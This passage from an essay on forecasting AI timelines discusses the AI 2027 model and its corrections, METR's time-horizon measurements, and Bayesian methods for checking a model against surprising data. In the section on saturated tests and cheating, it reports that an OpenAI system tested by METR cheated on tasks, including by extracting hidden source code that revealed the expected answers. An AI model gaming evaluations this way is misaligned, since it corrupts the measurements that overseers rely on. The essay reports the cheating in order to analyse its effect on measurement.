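Crox's work can also reasonably be called a repair, because he kept Davidson's equations and faster algorithmic progress gives no reason to doubt them. But replacing one fixed number with another would leave the model open to the same failure. A better repair is a distribution wide enough to have included the observed value. Crox goes some way toward this by running aggressive and conservative scenarios alongside his central one.

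### The AI 2027 model and its curve

In April 2025, a group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI development, along with a timelines model. The model's main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later, and the scenario's title was never a confident prediction.

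The simpler of the model's two methods extends the trend in time horizons measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It starts in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In about 45% of the simulations, each doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before. If T is the first doubling time, n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

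However large n gets, this never exceeds 10T, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at that point. The next table compares this curve with one whose doubling time is constant, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. It leaves out the model's further speedup from AI systems helping with research.

| Time since the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
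|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 3.5 years | 160 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 3.75 years | 256 hours | Infinite |

In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of the model and its code online. One objection was that the starting point hardly matters, because the 45 months depend on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on the present time horizon. A system that started at 15 nanoseconds would need 36 extra doublings to reach 15 minutes. On this curve it would complete them in 44 months, then go from 15 minutes to infinity in the remaining month. When a reader ran the full model with a 15-nanosecond start, its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

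The time horizon required for a superhuman coder also matters little on the accelerating curve. Lifland set it at ten years. Raising it to 125 years would delay the predicted date by less than three months, compared with 16 months if the doubling time were constant.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the nanosecond experiment should have changed two inputs instead of one. They argued that how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI systems already are, so a much lower starting horizon should come with a much longer first doubling time. That would be a reasonable model, but the code did not link the two inputs, so a user who changed one had to know to change the other.

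The critic also questioned whether the data supported this particular curve. METR's series then had eleven points, and the critic found that another curve fit them about as well as the accelerating curve, with the same number of adjustable parameters (three). By 2030 the accelerating curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit the past data. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the arguments for choosing one shape over another.

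### Arguments about the shape

Lifland's main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it. If such a system is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the time horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential.

Kokotajlo has a toy version of the argument, which he and a reader discussed in the comments that AI Futures Project, his research group, hosts under its posts. A person starts a task with little done and adds to it at a steady rate. An AI system starts with a head start, because it knows more, but works at a lower rate. The time horizon is the point where the person catches up:

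time horizon = head start / (human rate − AI rate)

If the AI has a head start of 1 and the human rate is 1 per hour, an AI rate of 0.5 gives a time horizon of 2 hours, 0.9 gives 10 hours and 0.99 gives 100 hours. When the rates are equal, the person never catches up. So as the AI rate improves steadily, the time horizon grows faster and faster.

The reader, also a physicist, was not persuaded. He argued that any finite system has a finite time horizon, and that performance typically rises with the logarithm of working time and then reaches a ceiling, so the straight lines in the toy model are wrong. An AI system doesn't need an infinite horizon to beat every person, since a software engineer might do ten years of actual engineering in a career. He added that chess programs passed the best human players long ago and have kept improving at a steady rate. Another reader pointed to Moore's law,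 the decades-long exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Better computers helped engineers design better chips throughout, yet the trend did not accelerate.

Lifland's argument shows that growth must become faster than exponential at some point if infinite horizons are possible. It doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025, or that each doubling gets 10% shorter. Lifland's experience suggested that the acceleration would start once tasks take weeks or months, and he found the chosen curve too aggressive at short horizons.

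### Corrections and a rebuilt model

The critic's most damaging test was to run the model backward. The model's multiplier for how much AI systems speed up AI research is about 1.1 in 2025 and, in Lifland's estimate, reaches 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. Extended back to 2022, the multiplier came out at about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing research down. Jurkovic himself estimated that they had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

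Lifland traced this to an error in the code. The program interpolated geometrically between 1.1 and 8.5, so the multiplier at the halfway point was their geometric mean, 3.06. He had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which runs from 0.1 to 7.5 and has a geometric mean of 0.87, so the multiplier should have been 1.87. Research in the simulation therefore ran far too fast in the middle years. Correcting this error alone made the median nine months later.

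Further corrections, some from a second critic, Peter Johnson, together moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid each critic $500 and maintained that the model was still worth publishing. They argued that people making decisions such as whether to start a long degree need some estimate of when AGI will arrive, and that without a flawed model they would have only intuition. The first critic thought it a mistake to base such decisions on a model with so little empirical support.

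The group's preferred method had a similar weakness. It began by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to estimate when AI systems would match the best human score. But the simulations used dates each forecaster had entered by hand, not this estimate. Jurkovic's dates were well before those the curve implied. Lifland said the curve had informed these judgments, and he later dropped the curve-fitting step.

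In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the whole model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model still extends METR's trend, but it allows for slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers. It also models AI's effect on AI research in more detail, separating the automation of coding from skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", which could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. With every input at its median, the new model puts this milestone in 2032, while the old one put a superhuman coder in 2027 to 2028. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to the new treatment of AI's contribution to research, which is where the critic had found the error in the old model.

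The rebuilt model keeps the disputed curve. By default, each doubling of the time horizon needs less effective compute than the last, about 8% less in the median case, but users can switch to steady growth. Lifland and Kokotajlo had concluded that their original 45% weight on accelerating growth was too low.

In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland published revised dates for AGI, which they define more strictly than this report does, as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Several newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the new medians with 2027, which had been the most likely year in the earlier forecast.

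Criticism and the group's own review of its equations drove these revisions much more than surprising data did. AI Futures Project says that improving the model changed its authors' views more than the new evidence did. Early evidence had seemed to favor the old model. Shortly after publication, new OpenAI systems landed close to an accelerating curve in a graph that the group had circulated. Kokotajlo described the result as consistent with AI 2027, but cautioned that it was far too early to tell. The curve was a separate illustration that didn't come from the timelines model. It made each doubling 15% easier instead of 10%, and it had a coding error of its own. The group later apologized and said that the model's central path was lower in 2025, so the comparison had understated how well the data supported fast progress.

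That defense is fair on the speed of progress in 2025, but a few points above a slow trend could equally come from a faster exponential, so they were little help in judging the shape of the curve. Someone found the fault in the research multiplier by running the code backward, which nobody in the group had done before publication.

### A model that makes no prediction

In comments hosted by AI Futures Project, a reader of the December 2025 model asked whether anyone could test it before an automated coder arrived or 2031 passed without one. The model does have implications for earlier dates. In the same comments, Kokotajlo said he looked forward to data on how much AI is already speeding up research, and would adjust the model's inputs if the data diverged too far from its output.

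Davidson's 2021 model does not use benchmark results, so they cannot contradict it. He presents its output as a prior that forecasters can update on other evidence. He also notes that someone who thought they could measure how far away AGI is, and how fast progress toward it is, might use that to argue for a much lower probability than his.

The model does not contain the likelihoods needed for such an update. Suppose an AI system passes a demanding benchmark in 2026. To use this result, a forecaster needs its probability if AGI arrives by 2036 and its probability if AGI arrives later or never. The central calendar-year version of the model gives AGI by 2036 a probability of 2.9% as of the end of 2025. If the result is twice as likely when AGI arrives by 2036 as when it doesn't, that probability rises to 5.6%. If it is twenty times as likely, the probability rises to 37%. The forecaster must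 supply this ratio by making an assumption about how benchmark results relate to the arrival of AGI.

This assumption may be wrong, and a surprise may refute it without affecting the timeline. This is the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A hypothesis rarely implies an observation by itself, but only together with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, conditions and the meaning of the measurement. If the predicted observation doesn't occur, then the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

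Bayes' rule can show how much to doubt each part of a model if the forecaster has a prior for each. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 70% to the hypothesis that AGI will not arrive before 2040 and 60% to the assumption that no system will pass a certain benchmark until AGI is less than five years away. For simplicity, the two are independent. If both are true, the probability of a pass in 2026 is only 2%, which allows for a faulty test. If either is false, it is 50%. The last two columns show the probabilities after a system passes in 2026, first for this forecaster and then for one who is surer of the assumption.

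| Prior for late AGI | Prior for the assumption | Late AGI after the pass | The assumption after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 90% | 24% | 75% |

The same result leaves the first forecaster undecided about AGI and doubtful about the benchmark, while the second still trusts the benchmark and comes to expect AGI before 2040. Neither has made a mistake. They reached different conclusions because they disagreed beforehand about what the benchmark measured.

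Linking assumptions are just as easy to overlook in models that do make predictions. Astral Codex Ten argues that METR's measurements rule out the shortest-horizon version of Cotra's brain anchor, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the world. But Cotra's "horizon" measures data, while METR's measures working time. The argument works only if the two correspond closely, which a defender of the anchor could deny.

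The AI 2027 group's successive models also contain a link of this kind, the time horizon an AI system needs to take over a company's coding. Lifland's figure went from ten years for a superhuman coder in April 2025 to about 125 years for an automated coder in December. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post argued for a lower figure because METR had tested most systems with basic general-purpose software around them, and purpose-built tools that split up long tasks and catch errors early might let a system do much more than its measured time horizon suggests. Lifland called the concern valid and a somewhat lower requirement reasonable, but said he had not thought the effect large enough to include. If a system with a time horizon of several years appears and companies still need their programmers, a forecaster can keep the growth curve and raise the requirement, or lower it if companies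 stop needing programmers at a much shorter time horizon.

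## Checking a model against surprising data

The critic who ran the AI 2027 model backward had no better model to offer, but he found its fault by noticing that its output for 2022 did not look like the real 2022. Statisticians call this model checking, which means testing whether the observed data look like data the model would have produced. It suits a forecaster who didn't expect recent AI progress and doesn't yet have another explanation for it.

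### Estimation and criticism

The statistician George Box argued in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) that scientists do two jobs. In estimation, they assume a model is right and work out which of its settings the data favor. In criticism, they look for reasons to doubt the model itself. Box (1982) wrote that Bayesian inference "completely solves the problem of estimation" and can also help compare rival models. But he thought it couldn't do the most essential part of criticism, because a Bayesian conclusion always takes the model as given.

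Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, show where the two jobs separate in the mathematics. A model and its prior together give a probability to every combination of data and settings, and this probability splits into two factors:

P(y, θ | M) = P(θ | y, M) × P(y | M)

Here y is the data, θ is the model's settings, and M is the model including its prior. The first factor on the right is the posterior, which serves for estimation. The second is the prior predictive distribution, the probabilities that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to possible data before anyone sees them:

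P(y | M) = Σ P(y | θ, M) × P(θ | M)

The sum runs over all settings. For the observed data, it equals P(E), the denominator in Bayes' rule. Dividing by P(E) removes any sign that the whole list of hypotheses predicted the data badly. Bailey and Box therefore advise looking at the posterior only after checking that the second factor does not discredit the model. Otherwise, they warn, the scientist is drawing inferences about a model "of questionable relevance".

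### The prior predictive p-value

A low P(y | M) means little by itself. Any particular sequence of 100 coin flips has a tiny probability under every model, including the right one. Box's solution was to compare the observed data with the other data the model could have produced. The prior predictive p-value is the probability, if the model and its prior are right, of getting data at least as improbable as the data observed:

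p = Pr[ P(y_new | M) ≤ P(y_obs | M) ]

In practice, a forecaster usually checks one feature at a time. They choose a test statistic T, which is any number computed from the data, and find how often the model would produce a value as high as the observed one:

p = Pr[ T(y_new) ≥ T(y_obs) | M ]

This version counts surprises in only one direction, which suits a forecaster who worries that AI is progressing faster than the model allows.

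The forecaster who considered only a 0.3 and a 0.5 chance of heads became nearly certain of 0.5 after 80 heads in 100 flips. The prior predictive p-value, which is the probability of 80 or more heads averaged over the two candidates, is about 3 in 10 billion. This is a strong reason to distrust both candidates, even if the forecaster has not thought of a coin that favors heads.

The same check works on Davidson's trial model. With one trial a year from 1956, Laplace's rule gave 64 straight failures a probability of 1/65, or 1.5%, which supports Davidson's decision to reject the rule. His central case gave them a probability of 299/363, or 82%. But the central case predicted little except that AGI would probably not arrive, so passing this check is only weak evidence for it.

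### The posterior predictive check

The prior predictive distribution depends heavily on the prior. A forecaster with a very vague prior will spread the predictions so widely that almost nothing looks surprising. The posterior predictive check, which the statistician Donald Rubin defined formally in 1984, uses the updated model instead. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended it and gave its p-value as:

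p = Pr[ T(y_new) ≥ T(y_obs) | y_obs, M ]

To compute the posterior predictive p-value, the forecaster draws one set of parameter values from the posterior, simulates a new data set with them, and calculates the test statistic T. After repeating this thousands of times, they calculate the share of simulated T values at least as high as the one from the real data.

In one of the paper's examples, from brain scanning, a model of how a ring of detectors picks up radiation had to match 22,464 counts. If the model was right, a standard measure of misfit should have been below about 23,000, but it was near 30,000, a clear failure. An improved model might have scored 22,000 or 20,000, and there was no standard cutoff for judging scores that close, because it was hard to say how many adjustable parameters a whole fitted image amounted to. Simulating from the posterior gives a comparison that doesn't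 require knowing that number.

The difference between the two checks matters when a single result is surprising. Suppose a forecaster thinks time horizons grow by a steady number of doublings a year. Their best guess is 2 doublings, with a standard deviation of 1, and the error in one year's measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5. That year's measurement is 5 doublings.

- Before updating, the forecast for the measurement centers on 2 with a standard deviation of 1.12, so 5 is 2.7 standard deviations too high. The prior predictive p-value is about 0.004.
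- After updating, the best guess for the growth rate is 4.4, and the forecast for a repeat measurement has a standard deviation of 0.67. The posterior predictive p-value is about 0.19.

The check removes most of the surprise because the model has already been updated on the data. Critics say this uses the data twice and makes the check too weak to find faults. In *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), Andrew Gelman replies that this is not a problem, because a p-value that isn't extreme identifies a feature of the data that the model fits almost automatically.

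I think both sides have a point here, since the checks answer different questions.

The posterior check shows whether any setting in the model can account for the result, which a forecaster needs to know when deciding whether to update the model or replace it. The prior check shows whether the forecaster expected the result, so it is the one to use when deciding how far to trust their own forecasts. In this example updating is enough, although the original guess was too confident.

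Posterior predictive p-values also tend to fall too close to 0.5, so 0.19 is stronger evidence of trouble than it looks. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior* (2016) warns that results from casually chosen checks may be hard to compare across problems, and points to better-calibrated versions. Bayarri and Castellanos (2008) compared several of these, including one that updates the settings using only the information in the data that the test statistic doesn't capture. A simpler option for someone tracking AI progress is to fit the model to earlier systems and check it on later ones.

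### Wrong prior or wrong model

A low p-value doesn't show which part of the model failed. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) distinguishes two failures. In the first, the data did not come from any process the model describes. In the second, called prior-data conflict, the prior put most of its weight on parameter values that the data rule out. Enough data can overcome prior-data conflict, but the first failure requires a change to the model.

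The five doublings in the last example conflicted only with the prior, since a growth rate of 5 would easily produce them. Ten years of measurements averaging 5 would move the best guess to 4.9. If the yearly measurements were instead 1, 2, 4 and 8, no steady rate would fit, and more data of the same kind would make the poor fit clearer. A conflict with the prior can also be permanent if the model fixes an input at a single value, because by Cromwell's rule no amount of data can then change that value.

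To tell whether the model or the prior on its settings is wrong, a forecaster first tests features of the data that don't depend on the settings, such as whether the points bend away from a straight line. If the model passes, they compare the summary that does depend on the settings, such as the slope, with its prior predictive distribution. *A limit result for the prior predictive* notes that Box's and Gelman's checks, applied to all the data at once, don't distinguish these two failures.

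### How far off is surprising?

Bailey and Box illustrate the second step with a textbook problem in which the prior guess for an average was 2 and ten observations averaged 4.2. They found no evidence against the prior despite this gap, because the prior was vague and had only as much weight as a tenth of one observation. Once they allowed for this vagueness, the gap was 0.986 on a scale where about 2 would be notable.

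You can't tell how surprising a missed median forecast is without knowing the forecast's spread. Suppose two forecasters both gave a median of 150 minutes for the best time horizon in late 2025, and the measurement was 320. Both missed by 1.1 doublings. If the first forecaster's standard deviation was 0.5 doublings and the second's was 1.5, the p-values are 0.014 and 0.23.

Summaries of forecasting panels often give only the median answer, which doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. Ten people can agree on 150 minutes while each is very unsure, so the disagreement among them doesn't measure their individual uncertainty. It would be better to also record each person's 90th percentile, the value they think the result has a 10% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, about one result in ten should exceed it. If a forecaster's 90th percentiles were accurate, the chance of at least four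 results in ten exceeding them would be about 1.3%. This assumes the questions are independent, but a single fast year for AI can push many results above forecast together.

A forecaster with a wide spread of predictions can find progress slower than expected even when it is fast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. He estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was faster than the long-run trend but well short of the fast scenario.

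### METR's trend as a worked example

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the 50% time horizon of leading AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster could use this trend to build a model in which the horizon doubles every 207 days, then test the model on later systems.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, 273 days later. The timeline model's 207-day doubling time implies 273/207, or 1.3, doublings between them. METR (2026) measured time horizons of 60 and 320 minutes on an enlarged set of tasks, an increase of log₂(320/60), or 2.4, doublings. That is 1.1 more doublings than the model predicts.

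The next step is to find how large a gap measurement error could produce. METR's 95% intervals were 32 to 106 minutes for the first system and 170 to 729 for the second. Measured in doublings, these intervals are 1.73 and 2.10 wide. A 95% interval for normally distributed errors spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard errors are 0.44 and 0.54. For independent errors, the standard error of the difference is

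√(0.44² + 0.54²) ≈ 0.69

The gap is 1.6 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. This is 3.6 doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with a prediction of 1.7. If this estimate has the same standard error as the one for Opus 4.5, the p-value is about 0.003. The next table shows how much these results depend on the choices behind them.

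| System and assumptions | Doublings above trend | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.5, original task suite | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Opus 4.5, horizon cut by 20% | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Opus 4.6, borrowed interval | 1.9 | 0.69 | 0.003 |
| Opus 4.6, its own early interval | 1.9 | 1.12 | 0.04 |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

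The original suite is the fairer comparison for a trend fitted to it, but it had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so its interval for Opus 4.5 was much wider. The 20% cut reflects METR's March 2026 correction of a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine reported METR's first interval for Opus 4.6 as 6 to 98 hours, nearly twice as wide in doublings as the borrowed one. The last row leaves out the tasks that METR has made public. Removing them cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, and most of that drop came from a handful of AI research tasks that Anthropic told METR it had not trained on.

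Assuming independent errors probably makes the gap look less surprising than it is. METR gave both systems many of the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise both horizons without changing the difference between them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the p-value for Opus 4.5 falls from 0.06 to about 0.01. The calculation also leaves out the scatter of real systems around any trend, which has the opposite effect. If each system's true horizon varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the p-value rises to 0.13.

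Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect time horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

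Later estimates show progress running further ahead of the 207-day trend. On the enlarged suite, METR's fitted doubling time was 131 days for systems since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, the 207-day trend would have reached about 6.4 hours by Astra's release in September 2026. A 40-hour working week is 2.6 doublings above that, which gives a p-value of about 0.01 with a standard error of 1.1 doublings.

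Some evidence suggests that the rate itself has also changed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other sources of error, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If the estimate is right, a new constant doubling time would fix the model only temporarily.

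### Choosing the test statistic

A model can pass one check and fail another on the same data. If a coin lands heads 50 times and then tails 50 times, the number of heads fits a fair coin perfectly, but the sequence switches between heads and tails only once, where a fair coin would switch about 50 times. Before seeing the data, a forecaster should choose a statistic that can detect the fault they care about.

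The calculation for Opus 4.5 breaks the second rule, since Opus 4.5 stands out because its horizon was so long. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the same month, and METR called its horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on-trend. METR later estimated that model's horizon at 173 minutes on the original suite, which gives a p-value of about 0.33 against the 207-day trend.

The choice of success rate can matter as much as the choice of system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete its research tasks. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these four numbers gives a 50% time horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, or 1.4 doublings in seven months. The 80% horizon grew only from about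 13 to 16 minutes, or 0.4 doublings. A seven-month doubling time predicts 1.0 doublings, so progress looks faster than the trend at the 50% success rate and slower at 80%. The 80% figures are crude because they are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses an 80% success threshold to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He is right that OpenAI's tasks give far shorter horizons than METR's. METR's own update also supports him for work that needs judgment. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who cares about AGI needs a model that fits both METR's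 chart and these weaker results.

### Saturated tests and cheating

A failed check may also mean that the measurement went wrong. METR's tasks, for example, became too easy for the best systems. Of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite, 31 take people eight hours or more, none takes longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

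The reason lies in how METR computes a horizon. It fits a curve for the probability that a system completes a task taking a person t hours:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6. If a system with that curve completes 60% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is about 32 hours. At 70% it is 66 hours, and at 80% it is 161 hours. With so few long tasks, passing two or three more can therefore double the horizon. The curve is also sensitive to mistakes on very easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper.

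Saturation can thus make ability appear to leap, and it can hide a real leap if nobody can measure ability beyond the suite's hardest tasks. In a January post (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

Cheating causes a similar problem. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its usual setup (METR 2026). In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts. The 207-day trend predicts a horizon of 5.1 hours for that date.

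| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Doublings above trend | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3.8 | 0.07 |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 5.7 | Near zero |

The last p-value uses the standard error of 0.69 from Opus 4.5. METR does not consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures may understate what the system could have done honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with tasks it never solved. Leaving them out removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

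METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable when judging one system's risks, but a forecaster who is testing the trend can't count METR's conclusion as evidence for it.

### Checking after every release

A forecaster who tests a model at the 5% level after each new AI system will eventually reject it even if it is true. Over ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem. Let P be the model's probabilities for each new result, given the results so far, and let Q be another set of probabilities that the forecaster fixes before seeing the result. After n results, the ratio is

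L = Q(x₁)/P(x₁) × Q(x₂)/P(x₂) × ... × Q(xₙ)/P(xₙ)

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if P is true, the probability that L *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20, and the forecaster can check L after every release and stop at any time while keeping the chance of wrongly rejecting P at or below 5%.

The proof uses a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each result at odds that are fair if P is true. The gambler stakes money in proportion to Q, so their wealth equals L at every step. Because the bets are fair, their average wealth stays at $1 whatever rule they use for stopping. If they stopped on reaching $20 and had more than a 5% chance of getting there, their average wealth would exceed $1, which is impossible.

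The METR data illustrate this, with P as a 207-day doubling time and Q as a four-month doubling time. L is 3.4 after Opus 4.5. After Opus 4.6, it is 28 with the borrowed interval, enough to reject the 207-day trend, but only 7 with the wider interval. Both figures account for the two comparisons starting from the same measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ville's guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because later data suggested the four-month figure. For it to apply, the forecaster would have to write down Q before the next release. Q can also be an average over several doubling times, as long as the forecaster fixes the weights in advance.

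The guarantee covers everything in P, including its description of measurement error. On its own, GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3-hour horizon multiplies L by about 2. The 270-hour horizon, with the borrowed standard error, multiplies it by about 19 million, even though the four-month trend predicts only 16 hours, which is too low by a factor of 17. A forecaster using such a test should therefore decide in advance how to count cheating and which measurements are outside the task suite's range.

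## Comparing the model with rival hypotheses

Unlike a p-value, the likelihood ratio L requires a second set of probabilities to compare with the model's own. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys thought every test of a hypothesis needs one. In *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939, he started from a difficulty that Box later addressed with his p-value. Even a true hypothesis gives any exact set of observations a tiny probability, so improbability alone would discredit every hypothesis.

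If one run of 100 coin flips has 52 heads and another has 80, a fair coin gives both exact sequences the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Compared with a fair coin, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time makes the first sequence about 300 million times less probable and the second about 235 million times more probable. Both sequences are equally improbable under the fair coin, so that improbability can't be what makes the second run suspicious.

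The two runs differ in their likelihood ratio, which Bayesian updating also uses. Under the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, this ratio measures how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over another. The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* gives the example of a medical test that is positive for 95% of infected people and 2% of uninfected people. A positive result favors infection by 47.5 to 1. Whether the patient is probably infected also depends on how common the infection is, and whether to treat them is a separate question.

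### Fisher and Jeffreys

R. A. Fisher's significance tests, from which Box's checks descend, need only the hypothesis under test, called the null hypothesis. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted to choose each test by its power to detect a stated alternative. In a 1938 letter Fisher complained that their method relied on "hidden postulates", which *Fisher's Alternative to the Alternative* (Senn, 2015) takes to mean alternative hypotheses. On Senn's reading, Fisher thought that a scientist who knew which alternative holds whenever the null hypothesis fails would already know more than the experiment was meant to find out. Fisher's advice, on this reading, was to pick the test statistics that have worked well in one's experience. Senn sympathizes, but doubts that any statistician has enough experience to choose on that basis alone.

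Jeffreys had two objections to tests of this kind. The first was that a p-value counts results nobody observed. The p-value of 0.003 for Claude Opus 4.6 adds up the probabilities of every horizon of 12 hours or more, although METR measured only one horizon. A true hypothesis may therefore be rejected, he wrote, because it "has not predicted observable results that have not occurred".

The philosopher Deborah Mayo replied in *Sir Harold Jeffreys' (tail area) one-liner* (2014) that counting the more extreme results makes a hypothesis harder to reject, since those results must be improbable too. For example, the exact sequence in the run with 52 heads is extremely improbable, but a fair coin gives 52 or more heads 38% of the time, so nobody would reject the fair coin. Jeffreys conceded that cutoffs based only on the observed result would usually lead to the same decisions as counting the more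 extreme ones. The first objection therefore matters less for whether a check fails than for how much a forecaster reads into a small p-value.

Jeffreys's second objection is more serious for forecasters. Rejecting a hypothesis without a replacement leaves a scientist with no way to predict anything. Newton's law of gravitation left a slow oscillation in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn unexplained until Laplace accounted for it a century later. Jeffreys claimed that a modern significance test would have rejected the law at every date in its history. Yet it guided astronomers to better predictions for centuries, and they could drop it only when Einstein offered a replacement precise enough to test. Until a replacement exists, Jeffreys advised, the size of the discrepancies at least indicates how large future errors are likely to be.

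A forecaster who followed this advice would keep using a 207-day trend that failed a check, but with wider margins of error. But Newton's law was off by small amounts, while errors in an exponential trend compound. Opus 4.6's horizon was 1.9 doublings above the trend after about a year. If the gap grew that much every year, the trend would be off by a factor of about 50 after three years, and a forecast that far off may be worse than a rough guess.

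### The Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Etz and Wagenmakers (2017), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace it to papers that Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys wrote between 1919 and 1923 and to a 1932 contribution by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. For a whole model with adjustable settings, each of these probabilities is the P(y | M) that Box used for criticism, an average over the settings. The odds form of Bayes' rule then shortens to:

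posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

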